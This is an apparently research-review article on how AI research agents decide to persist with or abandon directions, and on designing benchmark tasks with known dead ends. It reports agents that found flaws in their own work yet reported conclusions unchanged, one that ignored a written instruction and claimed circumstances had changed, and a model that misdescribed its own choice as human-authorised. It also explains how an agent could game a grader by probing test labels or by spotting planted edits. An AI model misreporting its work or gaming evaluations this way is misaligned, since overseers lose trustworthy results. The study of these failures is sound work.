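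More time alone might not change this. Lee and colleagues found that an agent's longer runs were no more likely to score well than its shorter ones, though harder questions may also have taken longer. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several more weeks wouldn't have led their agents to a positive result. These researchers had already tried to keep the agents from committing to a direction too early by requiring 48 hours of exploration before any writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still settled on a direction much earlier than they had planned.

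The researchers disagree about the cause. Kirgis and colleagues describe the main weakness as a lack of creative problem solving, but some of the coauthors see faulty reasoning or *epistemic lock-in*, in which an agent can't abandon a conclusion it has adopted. A clean restart should help an agent that is locked in, while one that has run out of ideas would probably fail again. The agents hardly ever restarted during the six-day runs, so those runs can't separate the two explanations. Tests of single decisions to change course, covered in the next section, are more useful for this.

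In Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the two senior members of the team acknowledge that they are known for their view that runaway automation of AI development by AI is unlikely to come soon, and that this could influence their work. They would like people who disagree with them to join future evaluations.

The shadow evaluations cover only two questions and five runs, including two early trials without extended reasoning. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. A software fault reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt the resets mattered much, because the two papers failed in similar ways. The choice of model probably matters more. Claude Opus 4.8 is no longer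 among the strongest models, and in *Into the Unknown* the newer GPT-6 Astra passed far more of the honesty checks.

Neither evaluation includes a clear success, so it is unclear whether the graders would recognise one. The review subagents in the shadow evaluations never recommended accepting a draft, but they may reject every draft regardless of quality. Lee and colleagues' automated judge agreed with the scientists on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its direction. This shows that the judge can recognise failure, but a grader that never accepts anything could do that too.

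## Persisting with a direction or changing it

Other studies look more closely than the six-day runs could at what happens when a direction stalls. Some compare agents' choices with people's, and others make an agent either stay with a direction or leave it.

An agent in the middle of a run often can't tell a hopeless direction from a sound one that it has carried out badly. In one experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues told their agent the core idea of the original paper's withheld method, so its direction was known to work. On the continual learning task, the agent still reached an accuracy of only 78.52, well below the baseline's 86.75. On a reinforcement learning task, the idea was to train a model that generates extra practice data, but the agent's version never generated any, and the run scored 71, against 4,101 in the original paper. An agent that judged the two ideas by these scores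 would wrongly drop them.

### Too few changes, or too many

Garikaparthi and colleagues also describe a habit they call "impatience and premature convergence". Once an agent had something that ran, it kept patching it and stopped looking for alternatives. In more than 20 attempts at continual learning, every method combined small trainable add-ons with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier classes, though the agents gave each version a new name. Scores levelled off after about nine hours, and another 12 hours and $10 brought no improvement. One agent spent eight hours waiting for a training job whose log had stopped changing. It noticed the frozen log and decided that the output was probably delayed. (These agents used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both now well out of date.)

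People's edits give some idea of how often it is normal to change direction. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun et al., 2026) compared successive versions of code written by people in seven Kaggle competitions with those written by two agents, Codex and MLEvolve. It counted an edit as a change of direction if it altered the underlying model, the data representation, the training objective or the validation method. People changed direction in 25% of their edits, Codex in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. Both agents used the same language model, so the difference between them probably comes from the software around it. Codex edits a single working copy, while MLEvolve builds a tree of variants.

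MLEvolve's changes of direction also helped less than people's did. Yan and colleagues scored each of the three steps after a change as +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. The average was +0.089 for people and −0.008 for MLEvolve, whose results got worse about as often as they improved.

Codex returned to an earlier approach only once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. The best human competitors returned in 9% of the versions where they could have, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Wu's best policy for problems of unknown difficulty also includes such returns, so the agents were missing a useful strategy. Yan and colleagues suggest giving agents a searchable record of their own earlier work.

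The comparison is uneven because people worked for weeks, while the agents worked for 12 hours on a small model, gpt-5.4-mini. Public notebooks also leave out whatever people tried elsewhere.

### Making agents commit

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) start from the worry that agents leave hard questions too soon for easier ones. They call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there.

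Station is a simulated research community of six agents built on models from three companies. The agents run experiments, publish papers in a shared archive and write to one another. A run lasts 300 *ticks*, and in each tick every agent receives an update and responds once.

Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents on course. In the first, one agent becomes the Supervisor and can no longer run experiments. After a period of working alone, every other agent must send the Supervisor a proposal and commit to that direction for at least 60 ticks. An agent may ask to change earlier, but the Supervisor should agree only in exceptional cases, such as when an essential software package is unavailable. The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and review its own work as an outside expert would.

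For the main test, Du and Chung took three papers from a leading machine learning conference. The agents received each paper's research question and experimental materials, but not its findings, and had no web access. One question was whether a program that had learned to solve box-pushing puzzles plans internally. It does, and researchers can change its behaviour by altering the plan. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. A language model then counted how many of these items the agents' final report stated and supported with evidence.

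| Task | Recovered by tick 100 | Recovered by tick 300 | Recovered without both mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in a puzzle-solving program | 72.4% | 75.8% | 57.9% |
| Patterns in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 70.4% | not tested |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 40.7% | 41.9% | not tested |
| Average | 61.2% | 62.7% | |

Two other research systems, one of them tested with three different models, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6% on average. They differ from Station in too many ways for that comparison to be strong evidence about persistence. The last column is better evidence because Du and Chung removed only the Supervisor and the reflections from Station. Recovery fell most on findings that need a second stage of work, such as altering the program's plan and checking that its behaviour changes. Without the Supervisor and the reflections, agents often detected the plan but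 went no further.

Agents persisted only modestly longer with the mechanisms, staying with a direction for an average of 67.0 ticks compared with 55.5 without them. Even unsupervised agents therefore stayed nearly as long as the rule requires. The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on long commitment. By tick 100, agents had had time for little more than one commitment period, but Station had already recovered more on the puzzle task than the reduced version did in a full run. The next 200 ticks added 3.4 points. With only three runs of each version, some of the gap could be chance.

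### Why persistence was likely to pay

The tests had guaranteed findings, which probably favoured persistence, so the results may not mean that agents should persist more in general. The effect on persistence is an inference, since Du and Chung ran no comparison in which there was nothing to find.

Each question came from a paper that had reported a finding, and for two of the three tasks the agents also received a trained model of the kind in which the researchers had made that finding. An agent that kept investigating therefore had a good chance of reaching a finding that earned credit. The scoring gave credit only for the paper's findings, so an agent earned nothing for correctly ruling out another idea or for having good reasons to stop early.

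The solver from the stopping model shows how much this matters. Suppose it succeeds at a rate of 0.1 per hour if the direction is sound, earns 100 for a success and pays 2 per hour. A supervisor makes it stay for a fixed time unless it succeeds first:

| Chance that the direction is sound | Average gain from a 5-hour commitment | Average gain from a 20-hour commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23 | 47 |
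| 50% | 11 | 15 |
| 30% | 2 | −7 |

The longer commitment is better when the chance that a question is productive is above about 44%, and worse when it is below that. A test that uses only productive questions could show a large benefit from a rule that would make results worse on ordinary ones.

The guarantee in Station was only partial, because a productive question can still contain bad directions. One of the puzzle paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with its findings, and gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5. The commitment rule kept agents on those proposals too. Station can perhaps tolerate this because several agents work in parallel and one good direction makes up for several poor ones, but a single agent under the same rule would take a bigger risk.

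It's also unclear which mechanism helped. The proposal had to explain why a human researcher would care about the direction and cite earlier papers from the archive, which may have improved the choice of direction without affecting persistence. During reflections, the system replaced each agent's model with GPT-5.5, so most agents got a second opinion from a different model. After 71.7% of 92 reflections, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their current direction, but Du and Chung don't give the same figure for agents that didn't reflect. They acknowledge that they haven't tested each part separately and that some models may have seen the puzzle paper in training.

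The researchers also gave Station two questions with no withheld paper behind them. In one, the agents studied how a model fine-tuned on number sequences can pick up another model's preference for cats. They found that this worked best with add-on modules of intermediate size, then explained why and found a way to restore the effect in large modules. Other researchers had independently reported the same pattern, but according to Du and Chung, later work found that it disappears when the learning rate suits each module size and there is enough training data. The agents had built on a pattern that depended on their settings, but the effort wasn't wasted, because their method for restoring the effect also worked for other animals in follow-up tests. Each question was run only once, and the researchers picked out the promising findings by hand, so there is no success rate to compare.

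### Instructions about when to switch

Du and Chung publish the eleven prompts that Station draws from for its reflections, and several are about switching direction. In one, the reviewer considers whether the agent is changing direction "after only a few failed experiments without understanding why they failed" or has the opposite fault, "endless characterization or certification of a futile approach", and writes a policy for when to switch. Another is a warning against trying to prove formally that a method is useless when most people already suspect it. The TabPFN agent failed in these ways when it switched too quickly and then spent days on an argument of that kind.

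The prompts might do harm when the answer to a research question is no, because they would make it hard for Station to report a dead end. In every reflection, the reviewer is instructed to "never make a global impossibility claim", and the agent that writes the final report is allowed to leave out negative results unless they matter to the main story. The Supervisor must refuse an early change of direction even when an agent reports negative results, unless the direction is truly impossible to continue.

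Nobody has measured what the switching prompt does by itself. If all eleven prompts are equally likely, only about eight of the 92 reflections would have used it. Yan and colleagues found that prohibitions can overcorrect. They gave Codex working rules based on human practice, which raised its scores in five of the seven competitions and left the other two about the same. But after one rule banned validating with a single held-out set, Codex never did so again, whereas the best people still used this method about a quarter of the time. A ban on early switching could overcorrect in the same way.

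### Overruling an agent from outside

An agent that has stopped can't follow an instruction to continue. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, built a program that watches an agent and can reopen the run after the agent finishes. A second language model reviews the evidence and advises whether to intervene. The agent's task was to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns.

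In one run, the program rejected a result that looked final and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. In the end, the agent kept the baseline. In another run, the program prevented the agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline. When Srinivasan and Paragiri instead added a paragraph to the prompt asking for mechanisms from other fields, the agent still stopped after one shallow pass.

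These few runs show that an outside program can force an agent to search more, but not that the extra searching improves results. It may have had little chance of helping here because the agent could use only certain inputs, such as dryness and rainfall, which left out lightning, wind and fires started by people. The baseline may have been close to the best achievable result, in which case the first run reached the right answer later and with better evidence.

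*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Amazon used an outside critic for the opposite purpose, to make an agent leave a direction. The agent improved a system for finding related books. The critic ran only when five rounds had failed to raise the best score by 8%, because noise had triggered it when the limit was three rounds, and a limit of eight had wasted computing time.

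In the clearest case, the agent had spent five rounds recombining the same compressed data. The critic told it that the problem was the input and suggested describing each book by what customers buy with it. Over the next three rounds, the share of customers' next purchases that the system found rose from 5.48% to 5.98%. This gain is suggestive at best, because a later version's score varied between test dates with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. The team also had no parallel run without the critic to compare against.

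In more than 150 experiments, an agent in a second Amazon system never met three quality targets at once, and it never questioned whether they were compatible. The engineers had to end the search themselves. They concluded that the targets conflicted and moved part of the solution outside the model. The agent also retried a training length that had already failed at least six times, despite a written instruction not to. Chandran and colleagues report that it justified such repeats by claiming that circumstances had changed.

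### Choosing between a plan and its correction

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests the decision to persist with a direction or change it. For about six months, senior researchers ran agents on 26 projects in six fields and stepped in when they thought an agent was going wrong. The team turned these interventions into 248 choices between the agent's plan and a plan based on the researcher's correction. A model reads both plans and the project's files from before the correction, then picks a plan.

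In 65 cases, the original agents kept a hypothesis or search strategy although earlier results showed what should change, and in 47 they declared success or failure before the evidence justified it. One agent wanted to train three versions of a model for 1,000 steps each, which could only repeat a known failure caused by too little training. The researcher asked instead for one version trained for the full 8,000 steps. Five models each answered this case twice, and they chose the researcher's correction in four of the ten responses.

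| Model, at medium reasoning effort | Chose the correction, with project files | Chose the correction, plans only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |

When given the files, four of the five models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Astra had the best result at any effort setting, 63.5%. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who were new to the projects, and who had an AI assistant available to explain the files, chose the correction 73.4% of the time.

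These percentages don't measure how often models judge research decisions correctly. Sun and colleagues collected 120 responses to each case from the same five models and kept the cases on which the answers varied. This removed nearly all decisions that the models consistently got right or wrong. Suppose models always get 700 of 1,000 decisions right, always get 100 wrong, and answer the other 200 correctly 39% of the time. Their overall accuracy is about 78%. If they always get 100 right and 700 wrong instead, it is about 18%. Their score on a benchmark made from the 200 disputed decisions is 39% either way. The gap between models and people could also be larger or smaller on ordinary decisions.

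Every case also begins with a researcher overruling an agent, so the agent's plan is always the wrong answer. A model that always changed course would score 100%, even though it would also abandon good plans. Detecting this flaw would require cases in which the agent was right to continue.

The difference between the two columns is more informative, because both use the same cases. On average, models chose the correction 55.8% of the time from the plans alone and 39.2% after reading the files. This drop fits the lock-in explanation, in which models adopt the earlier agent's conclusions from its notes. A lack of ideas can't explain it, because the models were shown the better plan. People did well with the same files, so the files held enough information for a good choice.

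In a project on simulating cloth, for example, the agent had set four of six parameters to zero and searched only the other two, although its best fits were repeatedly at the edge of the search range. The agent had chosen the zeros itself, without any measurements to support them, and used them in every run. Claude Opus 5 read the files, described the zeros as a restriction that a human had authorised, and voted to keep them.

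More thinking didn't reliably correct such mistakes. Sun and colleagues asked each model to reconsider its answers twice, without telling it whether it had been right. The first review corrected 422 wrong answers but made 302 right ones wrong. The second corrected 264 and made 305 wrong. In one project, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of coding problems because of a fault in the scoring program, and the agent planned to switch to a larger model. On its first review, Claude Opus 5 flagged the scores as suspect and chose to fix the program, but on its second it went back to choosing the larger model.

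Agents may also recognise a problem and do nothing about it. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, used an AI judge to look for failures in 800 research runs by eight agents. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. Stopping early, tuning small details and persisting with a failed approach together made up only about 3% of recorded failures, though the judge's labels are less reliable for failures of this kind.

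One of those agents had to estimate physical quantities in six problems, and its score was the average improvement over a reference method. It beat the reference on four, but a score of −12.1 on one problem lowered the average to −2.03. The agent correctly identified that problem as the most important. After one failed attempt to improve it, the agent decided that the data limited further progress and spent its remaining effort raising an already good score on another problem from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average only to −1.96. Fei and colleagues count this as misplaced effort, which is fair if the difficult problem could still be improved, but if the agent was right about the data, it had no better use for that effort.

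## Building tasks that contain dead ends

If designers mix feasible and infeasible tasks and know in advance which are which, they can tell whether an agent was right to give up. Feasible tasks are easier to make because one working reference solution shows that a task can be solved. Showing that a task can't be solved takes more than failed attempts, however many there are.

Designers therefore need some other reason to believe that every approach will fail. Sometimes they have a proof, as with the programming tasks of Zhong and colleagues, whose tests contradicted each other. Sometimes they can calculate that the target lies beyond a statistical limit. Often they have only a suspicion, because experts have tried and failed. The table lists the main ways of making such tasks:

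| Method | What the designer changes | Grounds for calling the task infeasible | How it differs from a real dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Flips some labels at random | A calculation | Real labelling errors aren't uniform |
| Missing resource | Removes a tool, file or permission | A check that no substitute exists | The gap is visible from the start |
| Shuffled data | Breaks the links between columns | The way the data were made | Real data without the effect still contain other patterns |
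| Withdrawn evidence | Deletes the data behind a known answer | A statistic recomputed after the edit | The answer may still be common knowledge |
| Replayed failure | Hides the outcome of a real project | Somebody tried and failed | Hardly at all |
| Open problem | Nothing | Nobody has succeeded yet | It may be feasible |

### A target that no classifier can reach

The limit on accuracy is easiest to calculate for label noise. Suppose the designer of a task randomly flips each label in a two-class dataset, such as photographs of cats and dogs, with a probability of 20%. A classifier that predicts an item's original label then has an 80% chance of matching the recorded label, while predicting the other label has a 20% chance. No classifier can therefore expect an accuracy above 80%.

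A classifier could still be lucky. On n test items, the standard deviation of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{n}}$$

which is 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, for 10,000 items. A target of 85% is 12.5 standard deviations above the ceiling. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on this kind of luck, puts the chance of reaching it below $e^{-50}$, or about 2 in $10^{22}$. If an agent does reach 85%, the flipped test labels have almost certainly leaked or the grader is broken.

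The same dataset with a target of 78% makes a feasible twin, but only if a reference solution reaches that score. A classifier that gets a share a of the original labels right has an expected accuracy on the noisy labels of

$$0.8a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.2 + 0.6a$$

It therefore needs to get about 96.7% of the original labels right to score 78%. On a harder dataset where the best method gets 90% right, the noisy score would be 74%, and both twins would be infeasible.

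This method works even when the dataset is public. An agent that has memorised every original label still can't expect to score more than 80%, because it doesn't know which labels the designer flipped. Access to the grader is a bigger risk. If an agent could run the grading script at any time, as in ResearchGym, it could change one prediction at a time, see whether the accuracy rose or fell, and so recover the flipped labels. The designer should keep the test labels hidden and grade a single final submission.

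The agent also needs a fair chance of discovering the ceiling. The task designer can flip the training labels at the same rate and include some training items twice, with separate random flips. The two copies then disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of the time. An agent that measures this rate can infer the 20% noise and the 80% ceiling. Without the duplicates, it would mostly see its scores level off a little below 80%, which could also mean its methods were poor.

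### Removing something the task needs

The infeasible tasks of Cheng and colleagues lack a necessary tool, so they stay infeasible only while the agent is limited to a fixed set of tools. An agent that could search the web or install software might find a substitute.

Similar problems affect calculations about hardware. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for a GPU with 80 GB of memory. At half a byte per parameter, a common form of compression, it takes up 35 GB and fits. The first calculation rules out only one way of doing the task, and the designer has to rule out the others too.

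Some planted obstacles are much easier to see. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes asking an agent for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, though YouTube was founded in 2005. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling. A task like this catches careless agents, but passing it shows only that an agent can spot an absurd request. It is little evidence of how the agent would handle a research idea that sounds reasonable but doesn't work.

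### Data with no signal

A dataset in which the effect is absent more closely imitates a failed research idea. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) made such data in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* by shuffling each column of a table separately. Every column keeps its values, but the values in a row no longer belong together, so any remaining relationship between columns is due to chance.

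They used 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether better-looking teachers get better ratings. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, analysed the data and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Under its instructions, a lack of evidence for a relationship called for a "no", so a negative result was an acceptable answer.

The agent analysed each dataset 100 times in its original form and 100 times shuffled. Each run also included one of five changes that shouldn't affect a good analyst, such as anonymous column names or an opening statement that the answer was probably yes. The table shows five of the datasets. Overlap measures how similar the two sets of scores are, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical).

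| Question | Average score, shuffled | Average score, original | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 |
| Do smaller student-teacher ratios go with better results? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 |
| Does having children reduce affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 |
| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary by culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 |

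On shuffled data, the average score for each of the 11 datasets was between 7 and 32, so the agent usually recognised that there was nothing to find. Some individual runs nevertheless reported a strong relationship. Rewolinski and colleagues traced these errors to misreading statistical significance and to trying several tests and relying on the one with the lowest p-value. At the usual 5% threshold, ten independent tests on data with no effect have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

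On the original data, the team considered a "yes" well supported if the average score was significantly above 50 and the overlap was below 0.2. Five datasets met both conditions. The one on student-teacher ratios failed only the overlap condition, which the team takes to mean that the agent's "yes" may not be grounded in the data. But the agent averaged only 17 when the same data were shuffled, so it wasn't inclined to say yes to noise. The overlap is probably there because its scores on the original data varied widely and some were low.

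A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a higher score. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual frequencies on the original data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Asking an agent how sure it is would therefore be a poor way to identify dead ends.

Shuffling ensures that an effect is absent, but a research team may also abandon an effect that is too small to be useful. When Rewolinski and colleagues made data in which the signal explained 1% of the variation, the agent's average score rose above 50 on two of the datasets, because even a tiny effect can be statistically significant in a large sample. Task designers therefore have to specify how large an effect counts as a success.

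Shuffling every column also leaves traces. In a table about people, height would no longer correlate with weight, and an agent that noticed this would know that somebody had altered the data. Shuffling only the outcome column avoids this problem. The designer could also shuffle one promising input column and use a reference solution to check that the other columns are enough to reach the target. The task is then feasible but contains a dead end, and a good agent should drop the useless column and continue with the others.

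Real data don't come with this kind of certificate. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey. They asked one to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no correlation. Both succeeded. The first estimated that symptoms fall by 0.0045 points per unit of vitamin D. The second found an effect near zero, with a 95% interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. The first agent's estimate lies inside that interval, so the results conflict less than they seem. A designer who used the second analysis to label the question a dead end would be treating weak evidence of an effect as proof that there was none.

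### Withdrawing and reversing evidence

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited data from tasks with known answers. Most of the tasks come from BAISBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They made three edited versions of each dataset. The neutral version reorders and renames the cells but keeps the evidence intact. The withdrawn version removes the evidence for the answer. The reversed version changes the data to support a different answer.

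For example, one question is which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a study of human tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data to withdraw the evidence, and swapped its values with those of PAX7, another of the four options, to reverse it. They checked that each edit had worked by recomputing a statistic, chosen beforehand, on every version of the file. For this question, the statistic was PECAM1's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average elsewhere.

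Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be settled by a single statistic like this. In four of those, the original data didn't support the official answer, which left 18. (Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems.)

Three Claude models answered 95% of the 18 questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When an edit removed the evidence, they still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They said that the data couldn't decide the question in only 35% of these runs, and in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. When an edit made the evidence point to another answer, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Zhang and Li's *evidence-grounded accuracy*, the share of original runs that were correct and matched by appropriate reactions to both edits, was only 41%.

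To test whether prior knowledge was getting in the way, they replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks:

| Claude models, ten gene tasks | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit kept after evidence was withdrawn | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could evidently analyse the reversed data, but when the names were familiar they often relied on what they already knew. This may be sensible, since a biologist who saw PAX7 behaving like a blood vessel gene might suspect swapped labels. However, most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The tendon question also asks which gene "was used", and the study did use PECAM1, regardless of what the edited file contains. The 41% therefore partly reflects how the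 agents interpreted the questions.

The multiple-choice format also weakens the withdrawn versions. The other three genes in the tendon question are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can still reach PECAM1 by elimination without the withdrawn data. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", credit for the original answer on withdrawn data fell by more than half, while accuracy on the intact data didn't change. As in the programming tests, agents were more likely to act on a problem when they had an acceptable way to report it.

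Reversed versions are a useful control. An agent that objects whenever data look odd would do well on the withdrawn versions but fail the reversed ones, where the data do support an answer.

### Replaying projects that failed

The most realistic dead ends are those that researchers ran into themselves. The designer can give an agent the same question and materials, hide the outcome, and see whether the agent discovers it sooner than the researchers did. Sun and colleagues turned real projects into tests of single decisions, and the records of those projects could also be used to build whole tasks.

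*ReplicatorBench* (2026) does something similar with published claims from the social and behavioural sciences, including some that failed when other researchers tested them on new data. A claim that fails to replicate may still be true. If half of all claims are true, and a replication confirms 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, then about 17% of the claims that fail are true. This matters if the task is to decide whether a claim is true in general, but not if it is to decide whether the claim holds in the new data.

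A designer could build a dead-end task from the Transformer changes that Zhao and colleagues retested by asking an agent to make one of the failed changes beat the standard design. But a careful agent might succeed with better-tuned settings, and the designer would then have labelled a feasible task infeasible.

Failures are better documented in medicine than in machine learning. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) presents TRACES, a benchmark that includes 100 pairings of an existing drug with a new disease. An agent estimates how promising each pairing is from the evidence available at the time, and the grader compares its estimates with later clinical and regulatory outcomes. A failed trial is stronger evidence of a dead end than a failed pilot experiment, although a different dose or group of patients might have given another result.

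Most fields have few such records, and the best-known failures are the ones an agent is most likely to have seen in training.

### Using open problems

Open problems need no editing, and nobody can look up the answer. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 82 of them for *OpenProblemBench*, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. They searched the literature for each problem and kept those for which they found no complete solution. The problems date from 1742 (Goldbach's conjecture) to 2025.

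Seven models each submitted one answer per problem, with up to 12 hours and no web access. Four other language model runs then graded every submission without a reference solution. Each grader listed what the problem required, checked the decisive steps and redid calculations where necessary. It then marked the submission as solved, partial or unsolved, and rated partial progress as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough.

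GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 14.0% of the problems judged solved. The graders disagreed about how many that was:

| Number judged solved, out of 82 | GPT-5.6 Sol as grader | Kimi-K3 as grader | GLM-5.3 as grader | Qwen3.8-Max as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

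GPT-5.6 Sol gave the two OpenAI models more solved verdicts than any other grader did, and gave the other three models fewer. It may favour work that resembles its own, or it may be better at finding errors in the other models' proofs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human experts need to check the verdicts, and that graders who agree may be making the same mistake.

A more basic weakness of the benchmark as a source of dead ends is that some of its problems appear to be solvable. All four graders accepted a solution to 10 of the 82 problems. If the graders were right, a designer who labelled the whole set infeasible would be wrong about at least 12% of it. One of the ten was feasible only because its wording allowed a disproof. It asked for a formula describing certain knots, and GPT-6 Astra showed that the formula couldn't hold.

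Yao and colleagues give a larger example of problems that were solved soon after experts had failed to solve them. Their collection has 110 questions that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, 85 of them with a computer-checked proof or an exact certificate, and another 90 that remain open. The team chose both groups, so the counts can't be used to estimate a rate of progress, but experts' failure to solve the 110 clearly didn't prove them infeasible.

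Failed attempts by agents are also weak evidence that a task is a dead end. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, one of the tasks that no agent solved had a working reference solution despite 33 failed attempts. Even for those agents, 33 failures rule out only an average success rate above about 9%, at 95% confidence.

Automatic checkers don't guarantee that a task can be solved. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that a checker can confirm a mathematical object that an agent has found, but the task is unsolvable if no such object exists. Two problems were removed from the FrontierMath list of open problems in July 2026 because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that UQ, a benchmark of unanswered Stack Exchange questions, has unreliable checking and some ambiguous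 questions.

In TRACES, Wang and colleagues describe *discovery challenges*, tasks whose answers become known only after the agent submits its work. In the first, on Parkinson's disease, the agent receives data on which genes help diseased nerve cells survive, then ranks existing compounds by how likely they are to protect the cells. It must support each explanation with a source that the graders can check. If the evidence is too weak for a firm conclusion, the agent can report that and receive a score for it.

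The organisers withhold some of the data until the agent has submitted its ranking, then use that data to check the ranking. Later, a laboratory will test the top candidates on cells. That test can show that a compound doesn't work, but it can't identify a good one that the agent ranked too low to be tested. The withheld data may reveal some of those compounds.

Until results arrive, TRACES relies on grading the process. Language models read a record of the agent's actions without seeing its final score and rate six things: tool use, error repair, handling of alternative explanations, consistency, evidence and statement of the results' limits. Across 409 runs with known outcomes, these ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the outcome scores. The correlation was 0.65 for tasks on training language models but only 0.24 for designing the shells of viruses used in gene therapy. A careful process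 is therefore some evidence of a good result, but nobody can yet check whether this holds for the discovery challenges.

### What these tasks cost

Flipping labels or shuffling columns takes a few lines of code, and most of the expense is in running the agents. Rewolinski and colleagues needed 2,200 runs for 11 datasets because single runs were unreliable. Eight datasets had a stable classification after five to ten runs, but the mortgage dataset needed about 100. The Terminal-Bench audit covered 28,801 runs and cost $105,933 in total, or less than $4 per run. A research task that occupies several GPUs for days would cost far more per run.

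Methods that depend on expert judgement also take a lot of work to prepare. Zhang and Li built and checked every edited version by hand. For TRACES, ten researchers with PhDs spent two months surveying possible problems. Wang and colleagues think building a faithful environment with a trustworthy grader is at least as hard as the task itself.

The feasible counterpart of each dead-end task needs checking too. Of the 78 unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks with a working reference solution, 53 had only one recorded run of that solution. If that run passed by luck, an agent may have been right to give up on the task.

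### How agents could recognise the planted cases

An agent can do well on these tasks by detecting the designer's edit instead of judging the research. While Zhang and Li were developing their tests, one agent discovered a swap because the header of a compressed file still contained an old file name. Some files also contained precomputed summaries that would have shown the original evidence. Zhang and Li fixed both problems by running every file, including the unedited ones, through the same program, which removed the summaries and standardized the headers.

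The task description can also reveal whether a task is feasible. If the noisy-label twins differ only in their targets, an agent that has seen a few of them could learn that 78% is feasible and 85% isn't. Keeping the target at 78% and changing the noise is safer. With 20% of labels flipped, the ceiling is 80% and the reference solution passes. With 25% flipped, the ceiling is 75%, and the target is about seven standard deviations above it. The instructions are identical, so the agent has to examine the data. The labels of duplicate training items would differ 32% of the time in the feasible version and 37.5% in the infeasible one, and about 1,000 duplicated items are enough to tell the two versions apart.

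Designers can test for remaining clues by giving a model the description and a list of the files, but no way to analyse the files, and asking which twin is infeasible. If the model does better than chance over many pairs, something other than the research problem is revealing the answer.

This precaution won't help for long if developers train models on the same kind of task. A model could learn to measure label noise whenever a target looks high, but still spend days on an idea that fails for another reason. Designers could train a model on tasks with missing tools and noisy labels, then test it on replayed failures to see whether it has learned anything more general.

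## Scoring the decision to stop

Suppose a test has 50 tasks known to be feasible and 50 known to be infeasible. The obvious score gives one point for each solution and one for each infeasible task that the agent declines. An agent that declines every task without trying scores 50, while an agent that never declines and solves 60% of the feasible tasks scores only 30.

Whether taking away a point for each feasible task that the agent gives up on fixes this depends on the mixture of feasible and infeasible tasks. Always stopping now scores 0, but with 80 infeasible tasks and 20 feasible ones, it would score 60, while the agent that never stops would score 12.

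### The agent that did nothing

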